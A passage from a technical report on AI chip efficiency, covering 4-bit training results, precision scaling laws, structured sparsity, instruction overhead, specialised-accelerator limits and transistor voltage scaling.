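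NVIDIA tested the recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, with an FP8 run as the baseline. The loss stayed within 1% of the baseline for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Test scores hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding, which NVIDIA suspects is noise. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the experiment simulated 4-bit rounding around ordinary BF16 multiplications, so it tested only accuracy.

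NVIDIA then used real 4-bit arithmetic on much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that has 120 billion parameters, uses 12 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of training, 7% of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero. In a comparison on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens, and switching back to BF16 returned the count to normal. NVIDIA attributes this to 4-bit rounding turning already tiny gradients into zeros.

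The largest public test of 4-bit training is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters (55 billion used per token) trained on 20 trillion tokens. A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. The average gap was below 0.4%. This probably understates how much 4-bit training raises the loss, because each copy started from weights that 4-bit training had produced. The last copy had the smallest gap, 0.03%, but this is weak evidence that 4-bit training doesn't raise the loss, because training from that point later diverged in both formats and the gap shrank towards zero as it did.

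Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several recipes and made full BF16 comparisons over a trillion tokens. Their recipe, Mosaic, cut the gap with BF16 by 0.24 percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.36 on a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token). Even with Mosaic, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in FP4. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares six 4-bit methods over 160 billion tokens, so its results may not hold in longer runs.

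| Model trained in 4 bits | Tokens | Baseline | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
| 8 billion, Mosaic | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| 30-billion mixture of experts, Mosaic | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| 8 billion, six methods | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 2.88% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | short BF16 continuations | under 0.4% |

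The gap seems to narrow as models grow. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap fell with compute across a series of small models but did not disappear.

### Precision scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits. They proposed that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model:

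L = A · N_eff^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. The formula has a cube because weights, activations (the data passing through the network) and the attention cache each lose information separately.

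The team trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens. They rounded numbers to integers of 3 to 12 bits, only in the forward pass. They then checked the formula on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

The compute used by a training run in this framework is proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits allows twice as many operations for the same budget. The best precision is therefore the one that gives the most effective parameters per unit of compute, which is proportional to (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P. This ratio peaks at the same precision whatever the budget, and Kumar and colleagues put that peak at 7 to 8 bits. They concluded that 16-bit training was wasteful and that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger.

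Setting γ to 3.9, which puts the peak at about 7.4 bits, shows how quickly the benefit disappears.

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Peak speed relative to 16 bits | Effective compute relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1x | 1x |
| 8 | 66% | 2x | 1.4x |
| 4 | 26% | 4x | 1.1x |
| 2 | 6% | 8x | 0.5x |

By this formula, going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the speed but increases effective compute by only about a tenth.

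The forecast for 4 bits soon looked too pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues had already noted that floating-point formats lose less than integers of the same width, most visibly at 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that narrow floating-point formats deviated greatly from Kumar and colleagues' formula. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method to move the best precision to about 4 bits, which beat all wider formats and was slightly better than 3 bits. The best precision therefore depends on both the training method and the number format, and it can change as methods improve.

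Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, reached a less favourable conclusion for very large runs. They argue that rounding also adds an error that more parameters or data cannot remove. In their simplest illustration, a weight should be 0.25, but the format allows only whole numbers. Training pushes the weight up when it rounds to 0 and down when it rounds to 1, so the rounded weight ends up cycling through 1, 0, 0, 0. However long training lasts, the average loss stays higher than if the rounded weight were always 0.

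Their formula keeps an effective number of parameters and adds two constants, one for rounding in the forward pass and one for the backward pass. They fitted it to 375 runs on models with 280 to 910 million parameters. On larger models or longer runs than those used for fitting, its squared error was 1.6 to 11 times lower than that of an earlier law without the constants.

The constants don't shrink, so they matter more as the rest of the loss falls, and the best precision rises with the compute budget. Kim and colleagues assumed that NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and that FP8 runs 1.8 times as fast. Under that assumption, the best choice for the forward pass switches from NVFP4 to FP8 at about 10^20 FLOP, and for the backward pass at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra used roughly 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, counting six operations per active parameter per token, which is above both thresholds.

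Theorists haven't settled whether the floor is real. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the field's understanding as mostly empirical. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified model of training with random rounding and concludes that low precision need not create an accuracy floor, although where the rounding happens changes how fast the loss falls.

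### What a 4-bit operation is worth

If a 4-bit run needs more operations than a BF16 run to reach the same loss, a forecaster should discount each one:

net gain = s / k

If 4-bit arithmetic is s times as fast as BF16 but the 4-bit run needs k times as many operations, the net speedup is s/k. The 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 run at the same peak speed, but in NVIDIA's comparison MXFP4 needs 1.36 times as many tokens, so an MXFP4 operation is worth about 26% less than an NVFP4 operation.

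The constants that Kim and colleagues fitted allow a fuller calculation for NVFP4 against BF16. Training a BF16 model with 910 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, for example, takes about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

1. The formula gives a loss of 3.02. Of this, 2.55 is irreducible, which leaves 0.475 that more training could reduce.
2. NVFP4 adds a constant error of 0.023. To reach 3.02 anyway, the 4-bit run must bring the reducible part down to 0.452, a cut of about 5%.
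3. The reducible part falls as compute to the power 0.24, so a 5% cut takes about 22% more compute.
4. Only 92% of the parameters are effective in NVFP4, so the model must also be about 8% larger.
5. Together these make k about 1.33. With NVFP4 running at four times the speed of BF16, the net gain is 4 / 1.33, or 3.0x.

The same calculation for FP8, which runs at twice the speed of BF16, gives a gain of 1.9x. Moving from FP8 to FP4 therefore gives a further gain of about 1.6x for this model, although peak speed doubles.

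Larger runs do much worse.

| Compute of the BF16 run | k for NVFP4 | Net gain, NVFP4 | Net gain, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.33 | 3.0x | 1.9x |
| 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 | 1.9x | 1.8x |
| 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 12 | 0.3x | 1.6x |

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments, and the last extrapolates them ten-thousandfold. A constant error of 0.023 also fits poorly with Nemotron 3 Ultra, where it would be almost 1% of the loss, more than twice the gap NVIDIA measured. NVIDIA keeps its most sensitive layers at higher precision, which Kim and colleagues' constants don't reflect, and the BF16 continuations may have been too short to show the full gap. The table supports the claim that the discount can grow with scale, but it is weaker evidence of the discount's size in a frontier run.

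Developers can also avoid much of the discount by finishing training at higher precision. NVIDIA found that switching to BF16 for the last phase, when the learning rate falls, closes most of the loss gap. If the last fifth of the tokens run in BF16 and the rest run four times as fast, the whole job runs 2.5 times as fast. With FP8 for the last fifth, it runs 3.3 times as fast.

Few training jobs reach four times the speed, because only the 4-bit multiplications run faster. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speedup of about 20% over BF16 from NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software. If the 4-bit multiplications ran four times as fast, that speedup implies they had taken up about 22% of the BF16 running time. The project trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and the remaining 1.5 trillion in BF16, so the whole run took about an eighth less time than it would have entirely in BF16.

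Lower precision helps large models more. Huang and colleagues cite a 1.9x gain over FP8 in training Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. But they describe only their inference figures as coming from the same hardware, so part of the training gain may be due to a newer chip. The techniques that keep 4-bit training stable also require extra high-precision work. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), which tests a 4-bit format for Huawei's AI chips, warns that this work can become a significant bottleneck at scale.

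Lower precision loses less of its gain in inference than in training, because the model doesn't have to learn while its values are being rounded. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of one model. Both solved 52.2% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 76.5% with BF16 to 75.4% with NVFP4, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, it fell from 24.4% to 22.1%. Memory traffic often limits text generation, and NVFP4 cuts that traffic by a factor of 3.6 by using 4.5 bits per value instead of 16.

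### Below 4 bits

The two remaining halvings, from 4 bits to 1, would yield less than a 4x gain in practice. Scale factors take up a larger share of memory as numbers get narrower. With NVFP4's block scales, a 1-bit format would need 1.5 bits per value, compared with 4.5 for the 4-bit format, so memory use would fall threefold instead of fourfold. A chip would also need circuits for the new format, and the narrowest format that Del Sozzo and colleagues list for NVIDIA's newest tensor cores is 4-bit.

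The bigger obstacle is quality. *QuEST* achieved stable training with 1-bit weights and activations, but even with its improved method, 3 bits was slightly worse than 4 for a given cost. Agrusa and colleagues interpret the failure of their all-FP4 run as a sign that the format cannot represent some layers well enough, and that better rounding won't fix this. A 2-bit format can represent even fewer values, since it has at most four codes compared with FP4's sixteen.

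Narrow weights can still save memory. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) studies models trained with very few bits per weight. In its formula, as in Kumar and colleagues', the effective number of parameters levels off as bits are added. Narrowing only the weights doesn't speed up the arithmetic in training, because the multiplications still run at the precision of the other input. Narrower weights help at inference, when the chip has to read them from memory. The attention cache, which stores earlier tokens, can be narrower still. Huang and colleagues cite one method that stores it in about 3 bits for language models and another that uses 2 for video.

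Compressing finished models also has a limit. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model after training does more damage if the model was trained on more data, and less if the model is larger. Small models trained on a lot of data, which developers favour because they are cheap to run, are therefore the hardest to compress.

The estimated best precision fell from 7 or 8 bits to 4 within a few months, and better methods might bring it down to 2, which would at most double peak speed again. But the 2026 evidence is mostly about making 4 bits work reliably, and current methods give little reason to expect a net gain in training from going lower.

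### Why a format gain can pass for a trend

A new number format raises a chip's peak speed as soon as the chip goes on sale, but developers take years to adopt the format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable AI models. FP16 and BF16 each gained their first users within two years, were used in half of new models by about the third year, and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be the standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training might come later.

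Slow adoption spreads a one-time gain over several years. If a lower-precision format doubles speed and its use spreads evenly over four years, average speed grows by about 19% a year. Three such changes in a row produce twelve years of steady 19% growth, which looks the same on a chart as growth from shrinking transistors. If no fourth format follows, the growth stops, and forecasters could not have predicted this from the earlier data.

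Developers of the most advanced models may adopt new formats earlier than Epoch AI's dates suggest. Many leading developers don't disclose their training formats, and early adopters tend to be near the frontier. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, already uses FP4 to train its expert weights and FP8 for the remaining components.

Because of this lag, the average training run could keep getting faster from narrower formats for several years after chips stop doing so. Blackwell gave NVIDIA's peak speeds their last such boost in 2024 and 2025. FP8 first appeared on NVIDIA's chips in 2022, so Epoch AI's projection implies about six years from first hardware to standard use. On the same schedule, FP4 would become standard around 2030.

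## Can sparsity and specialised circuits keep giving?

Dally credited complex instructions with 12.5x of the thousandfold gain up to 2022 and structured sparsity with 2x. By his energy figures, complex instructions can add little more. Sparsity offers at most a 2x gain in theory, and few users of large models seem to get any of it.

### How two-in-four sparsity works

NVIDIA's sparse tensor cores need at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. Trained networks don't have this pattern, so a developer first prunes the model by zeroing the two least important weights in each group of four. If the weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6, pruning keeps 0.9 and −0.6. Memory then holds only those two, each with a 2-bit index giving its position in the group. If the four inputs are 2, 5, 4 and 1, the tensor core uses the indices to select the 2 and the 1. It does two multiplications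 instead of four and gets 1.2, whereas the original weights would have given 0.9.

The multipliers process each group in half the time. *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch* (2021) describes a small matrix multiplication that takes an A100 two clock cycles with ordinary weights and one with pruned weights. The speedup cannot exceed 2x, because the pattern removes exactly half the work.

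Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, describes restrictions that keep the real gain below the nominal one. Only one of the two matrices being multiplied can be sparse. The speedup also covers only the multiplication, so if the sparse matrix holds data the model produces as it runs, the chip must spend extra time pruning it.

Memory use falls by less than half because the indices take up space. Ignoring scale factors, pruning compresses k-bit weights by a factor of 2k/(k + 2). That is 1.8x for 16-bit values, 1.6x for 8-bit values and 1.3x for 4-bit values, so sparsity saves less memory as number formats get narrower. For FP4, Blackwell chips use a different pattern that keeps or drops values in adjacent pairs. This halves the space for indices but leaves less choice about which values to drop.

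### What sparsity delivers and what it costs

Qin timed the linear layers of language models on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs and found that sparsity made them 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as ordinary layers in the same format. The gain for a whole model was smaller. On an H100, a pruned FP8 version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, processed prompts 27% faster than the unpruned version and generated text 16% to 18% faster.

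Switching to a narrower number format works better than pruning if the chip supports one. In theory, pruning a 16-bit layer or converting it to FP8 doubles its speed, but Qin found FP8 faster on all three GPUs, and pruning produced 5 to 16 times as much error. Rounding adds a small error to each value, which halves with each extra bit. Pruning deletes half the values, and storing the rest more precisely doesn't recover them. For random numbers drawn from a bell curve, pruned 8-bit values have a relative error of 36%, while unpruned 5-bit integers, which take up the same memory, have an error of 5.5%.

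Sparsity is therefore most useful when combined with the narrowest number format a chip supports, but in that format it damages the model unless the developer retrains it. Qin tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 250 school mathematics problems.

| Version of the model | FP8, two in four | FP4, Blackwell's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 55.2% | 46.0% |
| Pruned, no retraining | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 30.8% | 13.2% |
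| Pruned, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 63.2% | not tested |

With so few problems, each score is uncertain by about six points, so the longest retraining run probably restored the model's original performance without improving on it. That run also used different data from the shorter ones. Text prediction, an ordinary measure of retraining, can be misleading. The model retrained on 1 billion tokens predicted text about as well as the one retrained on 13 billion but solved half as many problems.

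Pruning also makes larger models less accurate. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning half the weights cut the reasoning accuracy of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, from 54% to 15%. The size of the loss depends heavily on the pruning method. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which averaged 71.7% on four benchmarks before pruning. The best existing method they tried lowered the average to 60.3%, and another lowered it to 19.0%. When they instead pruned only half of each matrix in the feed-forward layers, the model averaged 70.8% without retraining, but text generation on a B200 sped up by at most 1.2x.

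Training gains even less from sparsity. In the standard recipe from NVIDIA's *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021), developers train the full model, prune it and then repeat the training, which doubles training time to make inference more efficient. Pruning from the start avoids the second run, but according to *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), the set of zeroed weights can then change at every step, which makes the loss jump.

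The evidence on usage is indirect but suggests low demand. According to Qin, vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running and compressing language models, removed support for the pattern in 2026 because few users relied on it. Large AI companies run their own software and could be using sparsity without saying so, and AMD and Meta have also built it into their chips. But NVIDIA has put less emphasis on sparsity in its latest designs. By NVIDIA's figures, ordinary FP4 speed rose from 10,000 to 15,000 trillion operations per second between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, while sparse FP4 speed stayed at 20,000 trillion, so the speedup from sparsity fell from 2x to 1.33x.

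Dally's thousandfold gain is about 500x for users who don't prune their models. It is about 600x if pruning makes a model run 1.2 times as fast, as in Qin's test.

Sparser patterns could allow larger gains. Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, suggested keeping 25% or even 10% of values, for gains of up to 4x or 10x, and making activations sparse as well as weights. The loss of information would grow quickly, though. If the values follow a bell curve, keeping the largest two in every four discards 13% of the sum of squares, and keeping only the largest discards 38%. Dally also called a real energy saving from sparsity "surprisingly difficult" to get, because handling irregular data can use up the energy saved on arithmetic. Two research chips he worked on, EIE and SCNN, gave only marginal gains once he counted the whole system.

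### Mixtures of experts are a saving in software

Engineers also call mixture-of-experts models sparse, but these models save computation through their design, not through the chip's sparsity hardware. For each token, a small routing network selects a few blocks of weights, called experts, and the model skips the rest. The chip multiplies the selected experts' weights as ordinary matrices, with no zeros to skip. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token, and would do so on a chip without sparsity hardware.

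The reduction in operations therefore counts as algorithmic efficiency. Also crediting the chip for the 90% of parameters that the model doesn't use would count the saving twice.

The same mistake is easy to make with two-in-four sparsity, because a chip's sparse peak rate counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. An H100 rated at 4,000 trillion sparse FP8 operations per second performs about 2,000 trillion. An analyst who halves a model's operation count to account for pruning, then divides by the sparse rate, will calculate a fourfold speedup when the hardware can deliver at most twofold. The analyst should either halve the count and use the ordinary rate, or keep the full count and use the sparse rate.

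Mixtures of experts can also lower utilisation. If each expert processes a tenth of the tokens, the chip reuses each weight a tenth as often after fetching it. A chip that needs about 300 tokens in a batch to run an ordinary layer at full speed would then need about 3,000. Smaller batches lose some of the saving in operations.

### How much instruction overhead is left

An ordinary processor uses far more energy on the fixed overhead of each instruction than on the arithmetic. Dally cites an ARM chip that uses about 250 picojoules per instruction, while a 16-bit addition needs only 0.032 picojoules. GPUs have simpler control circuits and use about 30 picojoules per instruction, and tensor cores spread that overhead over a whole matrix multiplication.

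Dally's energy figures for four NVIDIA instructions show how far this has gone. Adding the 30 picojoules of overhead to each figure gives the largest gain still available from removing that overhead.

| Instruction | Work done | Arithmetic | Total with overhead | Overhead's share of total | Largest remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | one FP16 multiply-and-add | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 95% | 21x |
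| HDP4A | FP16 dot product of four pairs | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 83% | 6x |
| HMMA | FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 21% | 1.27x |
| IMMA | INT8 matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 190 pJ | 16% | 1.19x |

Dally's percentages for HFMA and HDP4A express overhead relative to the arithmetic energy, while those for HMMA and IMMA appear to express it as a share of total energy. If so, removing all the overhead from the 8-bit IMMA instruction would save about a sixth of its energy. If his 16% were instead a ratio to the arithmetic energy, the saving would be about a seventh.

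The step from single operations to matrices cut the possible gain from 21x to 1.27x. No later design can repeat a step of that size, because arithmetic now uses most of the energy. Later chips have probably captured some of the remaining 1.19x, since these figures describe the tensor cores of 2017 and 2018. According to NVIDIA, a matrix instruction then used a group of 8 threads (parallel streams of instructions), while one on Hopper uses 128. Blackwell lets two neighbouring processor blocks share the inputs of one multiplication.

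Narrower formats partly undo this progress. If a 4-bit version of the 8-bit matrix instruction did the same number of operations with a quarter of the arithmetic energy, it would use 40 picojoules for arithmetic and still use 30 for overhead, which would bring overhead back up to 43% of the total. Designers have to keep enlarging the matrices just to stop overhead's share from growing, so the gains credited to narrower formats already include part of the benefit of larger matrices.

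Specialised designs can also save energy by moving data less. Dally reports that a scheme that reuses data at several levels of a chip's memory improved energy efficiency by 43% in simulations of an image-recognition network. This gain is larger than any still available from cutting instruction overhead, but reuse cannot reduce data movement below the minimum the calculation requires.

### Moving chip area to AI

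NVIDIA has also made room for AI circuits by removing others. The B300 is made with the same process as the B200 and has the same number of dies and transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that peak FP64 speed fell from 40 trillion operations per second to 1.39 trillion, a drop of 97%. INT8 speed fell nearly as far, and in exchange FP4 speed rose by half.

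Part of that increase may have come from higher power, since the maximum rating rose from 1,200 to 1,400 watts. FP4 speed per watt improved by about 1.3x. NVIDIA hasn't said how much area the removed circuits occupied, so the share of the gain that came from freed area is unknown.

Little is left to cut in any case. On the same figures, the B300 keeps about 3.5% of the B200's FP64 speed and 7% of its INT8 speed. If the cuts so far account for the whole 50% increase in FP4 speed, removing the rest would add only another 1% to 3% at the same rate. NVIDIA could cut other parts of the chip, such as the video and image decoders, but the total area is fixed and much of it holds memory and wiring that AI needs.

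### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how far specialised chips can improve once transistors stop improving. They start by splitting every gain into two factors:

total gain = gain from better transistors × gain from better design

Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated the transistor factor with a model built from the specifications of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's process node, size, clock speed and power limit to predict how much faster or more efficient it should be than an older chip if both designs used their transistors equally well. Dividing the actual gain by this prediction gives the design factor, which they call the chip specialisation return. A value of 1 means that the newer design uses its transistors only as well as the older one.

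In the model, an 800-square-millimetre chip on a 5-nanometre process could be about 1,000 times as fast as a small 45-nanometre chip if all its transistors could run. An 800-watt power limit reduces this to about 300 times.

They applied the method to four kinds of chip, including field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which users can rewire after manufacture. They then projected how much more each kind could improve at 5 nanometres, which the industry's roadmap treated as the last node.

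| Task and chip | Past gain in speed | Part due to design | Projected further gain in speed | Projected further gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, dedicated chips | 64x | none in the fastest chips | 3x to 130x | 1.2x to 14x |
| Game graphics, GPUs | 16x | 1.0x to 1.6x | 1.4x to 2.5x | 1.4x to 1.7x |
| Neural networks, FPGAs | 22.5x | up to 6x | 2.1x to 3.4x | 2.7x to 3.5x |
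| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips | 600x per unit of area | about 2x | 2x to 20x | 1.4x to 5x |

In Bitcoin mining, better transistors supplied about 300x of the 600x gain. The calculation never changes, so designers quickly ran out of better ways to design circuits for it. Design contributed much more in neural networks, which were a young field with new algorithms, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected that contribution to level off as the field matured.

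The projections are rough. Each range comes from fitting a straight line and a logarithmic curve to the best existing chips and extending both to 5 nanometres. For video decoding, the two results differ by a factor of more than 40, so they give little indication of where the limit is.

Some of the physical assumptions have proved more accurate than others. The model predicts around 100 billion transistors for a large 5-nanometre chip, and each of Blackwell's two dies has 104 billion on a slightly newer process. But Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that a GPU would have a single die and use 345 watts, while Blackwell Ultra has two dies and uses up to 1,400 watts. They also assumed that manufacturing would stop at 5 nanometres, but NVIDIA's Rubin uses a 3-nanometre process. Chips have therefore exceeded the projected physical limits partly by using more silicon and power, which the projections held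 fixed.

The neural-network projection proved far too low as a limit on AI. It projected 3 to 4.6 trillion operations per second for the best FPGA, while an H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 1,000 trillion. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is measured performance on two image-recognition networks and the second is a theoretical maximum. But most of the gap comes from a change in the type of chip, which a projection for FPGAs could not include.

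Dally's thousandfold gain for NVIDIA's chips from 2012 to 2022 came with about 11 times as many transistors, based on Epoch AI's trend. In a simplified version of the method that uses only transistor counts, design, including number formats and sparsity, would account for the remaining gain of about 90x. That is far more than in any of the four case studies except the first move to a new kind of chip.

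The newer figures look much more like a limit on design gains. By NVIDIA's count, Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper and 2.5 times the FP8 speed, so speed per transistor has not improved when the number format is held fixed. Blackwell Ultra's FP4 speed is 7.5 times Hopper's FP8 speed. Dividing by the 2.6x increase in transistors leaves a 2.9x gain from design. The narrower format accounts for 2x and the changes in Blackwell Ultra for 1.5x, which leaves a factor slightly below 1 for ordinary design improvements. Two chips are a small sample, and this calculation ignores clock speed and power, but the result agrees with the energy figures for matrix instructions.

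### When the workload changes

These ceilings arguably apply only to one task on one kind of chip, so a new task could open up new savings. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data partly support this argument. Compared only with each other, dedicated Bitcoin chips improved 600-fold, but the best were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the baseline, an ordinary processor. Google's first TPU was similarly about 80 times as energy-efficient as ordinary processors on neural networks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the boost from a new kind of chip non-recurring. Each change does give its boost only once, but another change remains possible.

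*Defying Moore* argues that AI chips still have a lot to gain from better design. It describes Galileo, a proposed chip that drops FP64 and replaces much of a GPU's control machinery with simpler tiles. In simulations, Galileo on an old 12-nanometre process outperforms the A100 and H100, which use 7 and 5 nanometres. The paper estimates that moving from 12 to 5 nanometres makes a chip up to 2.6 times as fast on language models, so Galileo would have to make up roughly that much through design. Nobody has shown this on a finished chip with mature software, and a design usually performs better in simulation than when manufactured.

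The study also shows why faster arithmetic alone can't deliver very much. It divides a job's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays:

speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

Each r is a share of the original running time, and each s is the speedup of that part. For a typical language model, arithmetic takes 64% of the time, bandwidth 26% and delays 10%. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast. If bandwidth stays the same and delays shrink by a factor of 2.6, the whole job runs 2.9 times as fast. Specialised multipliers face the same limit, because even infinitely fast arithmetic would speed up this job by less than 2.8x if bandwidth and delays didn't improve.

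So far, changes in AI have not required a different kind of multiplier. Image-recognition networks and language models both spend most of their operations on matrix multiplication, so tensor cores work for both. Inference shifts the balance between arithmetic and memory access more than a new type of network does, because generating text one token at a time leaves the multipliers idle while the chip fetches data from memory.

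Blackwell Ultra is a fair test of what a chip gains from being redesigned for inference, because it kept Blackwell's process and transistor count. NVIDIA made FP4 faster and doubled the speed of the circuits that calculate exponentials, which attention uses to turn scores into weights. Those circuits had barely improved between Hopper and Blackwell, while matrix multiplication sped up. NVIDIA puts the resulting gain at up to 2x for attention layers. Memory capacity also rose by half. These gains are useful but much smaller than the 12.5x from complex instructions, and faster exponentials help only until another step becomes the bottleneck.

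NVIDIA's marketing suggests a much larger gain. It says a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips has 50 times the "AI factory output" of Hopper systems. NVIDIA gets this figure by multiplying a tenfold increase in speed per user by a fivefold increase in throughput per megawatt. Only the throughput figure measures energy efficiency, and the comparison also uses FP8 for Hopper but FP4 for Blackwell Ultra.

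A more radical inference chip could keep the weights close to the multipliers. On Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit word takes 640 picojoules from main memory, 50 from a large on-chip memory and 5 from a small one beside the arithmetic circuits. Moving all the weights onto the chip would therefore cut the energy of fetching them by up to 13x. But these on-chip memories hold megabytes, while Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of main memory, so a large model would have to be spread over a great many chips, which would use energy sending data to each other.

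An NVIDIA test chip gives some idea of how much efficiency could still improve. Made on a 5-nanometre process, it reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, about 11 times the figure for a Blackwell GPU in FP4 at full power. But it ran at its lowest voltage, where circuits are slow, with half its input values set to zero, and it measures only 0.153 square millimetres. A data-centre chip also needs main memory and fast links to other chips, and running at such a low voltage would take far more silicon for the same speed, so buyers could expect only part of the elevenfold gain.

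## How long can the repeatable gains continue?

Once the one-time gains run out, hardware progress depends on denser transistors, less energy per switch, better memory and better packaging. The longest record of such progress is Koomey's law, the trend in computation per joule. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, computation per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that. Annual growth fell from 59% to 29%, close to the 30% a year by which speed per watt rose from the A100 to the B200. Much of the slowdown occurred because supply voltage stopped falling as transistors shrank.

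### Why voltage stopped falling

A chip changes a bit by charging or discharging a small capacitance in a transistor or a wire. A full cycle uses an energy of

E = C · V²

where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. For decades, engineers reduced the voltage in proportion to the size of the transistor, a recipe known as Dennard scaling. Shrinking every dimension to 70% cuts C to 70%, and cutting V to 70% reduces V² to 49%, so the energy per switch falls to 34%. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, yet together they use only 70% of the old power at the same clock speed. Designers could spend the difference on a clock about 40% faster.

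If the voltage stays the same, the energy per switch falls only to 70% of its previous value. Each generation then gets 1.4 times as much switching from a joule, compared with 2.9 times under Dennard scaling. Fitting twice as many transistors into the same area also raises its power use by 40%, even at the same clock speed.

Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak current when switched off. At room temperature, this leakage drops by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage is below the threshold at which the transistor turns on. Designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast, and each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold can increase leakage tenfold.

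Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage was 0.01% of switching power when transistors measured a micrometre and about 10% at 100 nanometres. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 nanoamps, as transistors in some older designs did, the chip would waste 520 watts. FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, cut that to about a hundredth of a watt in the 2010s. But the 60-millivolt rule applies to FinFETs too, and chips still run at about 0.7 volts.

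The industry's roadmap projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, which would save 27% of the switching energy. One analysis puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. According to other analyses, some circuits are most efficient near 0.2 volts, where switching takes a twelfth of today's energy. Circuits run much more slowly at that voltage, however, so a chip would need far more silicon to match today's speed.

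Wires add to the problem because their capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. At a fixed voltage, sending a signal along a wire therefore takes less energy only if the wire is shorter.

### What the manufacturing roadmap offers

TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's AI chips, publishes targets for its upcoming manufacturing processes. The efficiency gains below are the best case at unchanged speed, but a customer can take part of the gain as higher speed instead.

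| Process | Planned production | Compared with | Energy efficiency | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | around the end of 2026 | N2P | up to 1.25x | not given |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 1.09x to 1.11x | 1.02x to 1.03x |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | up to 1.43x | over 1.2x |
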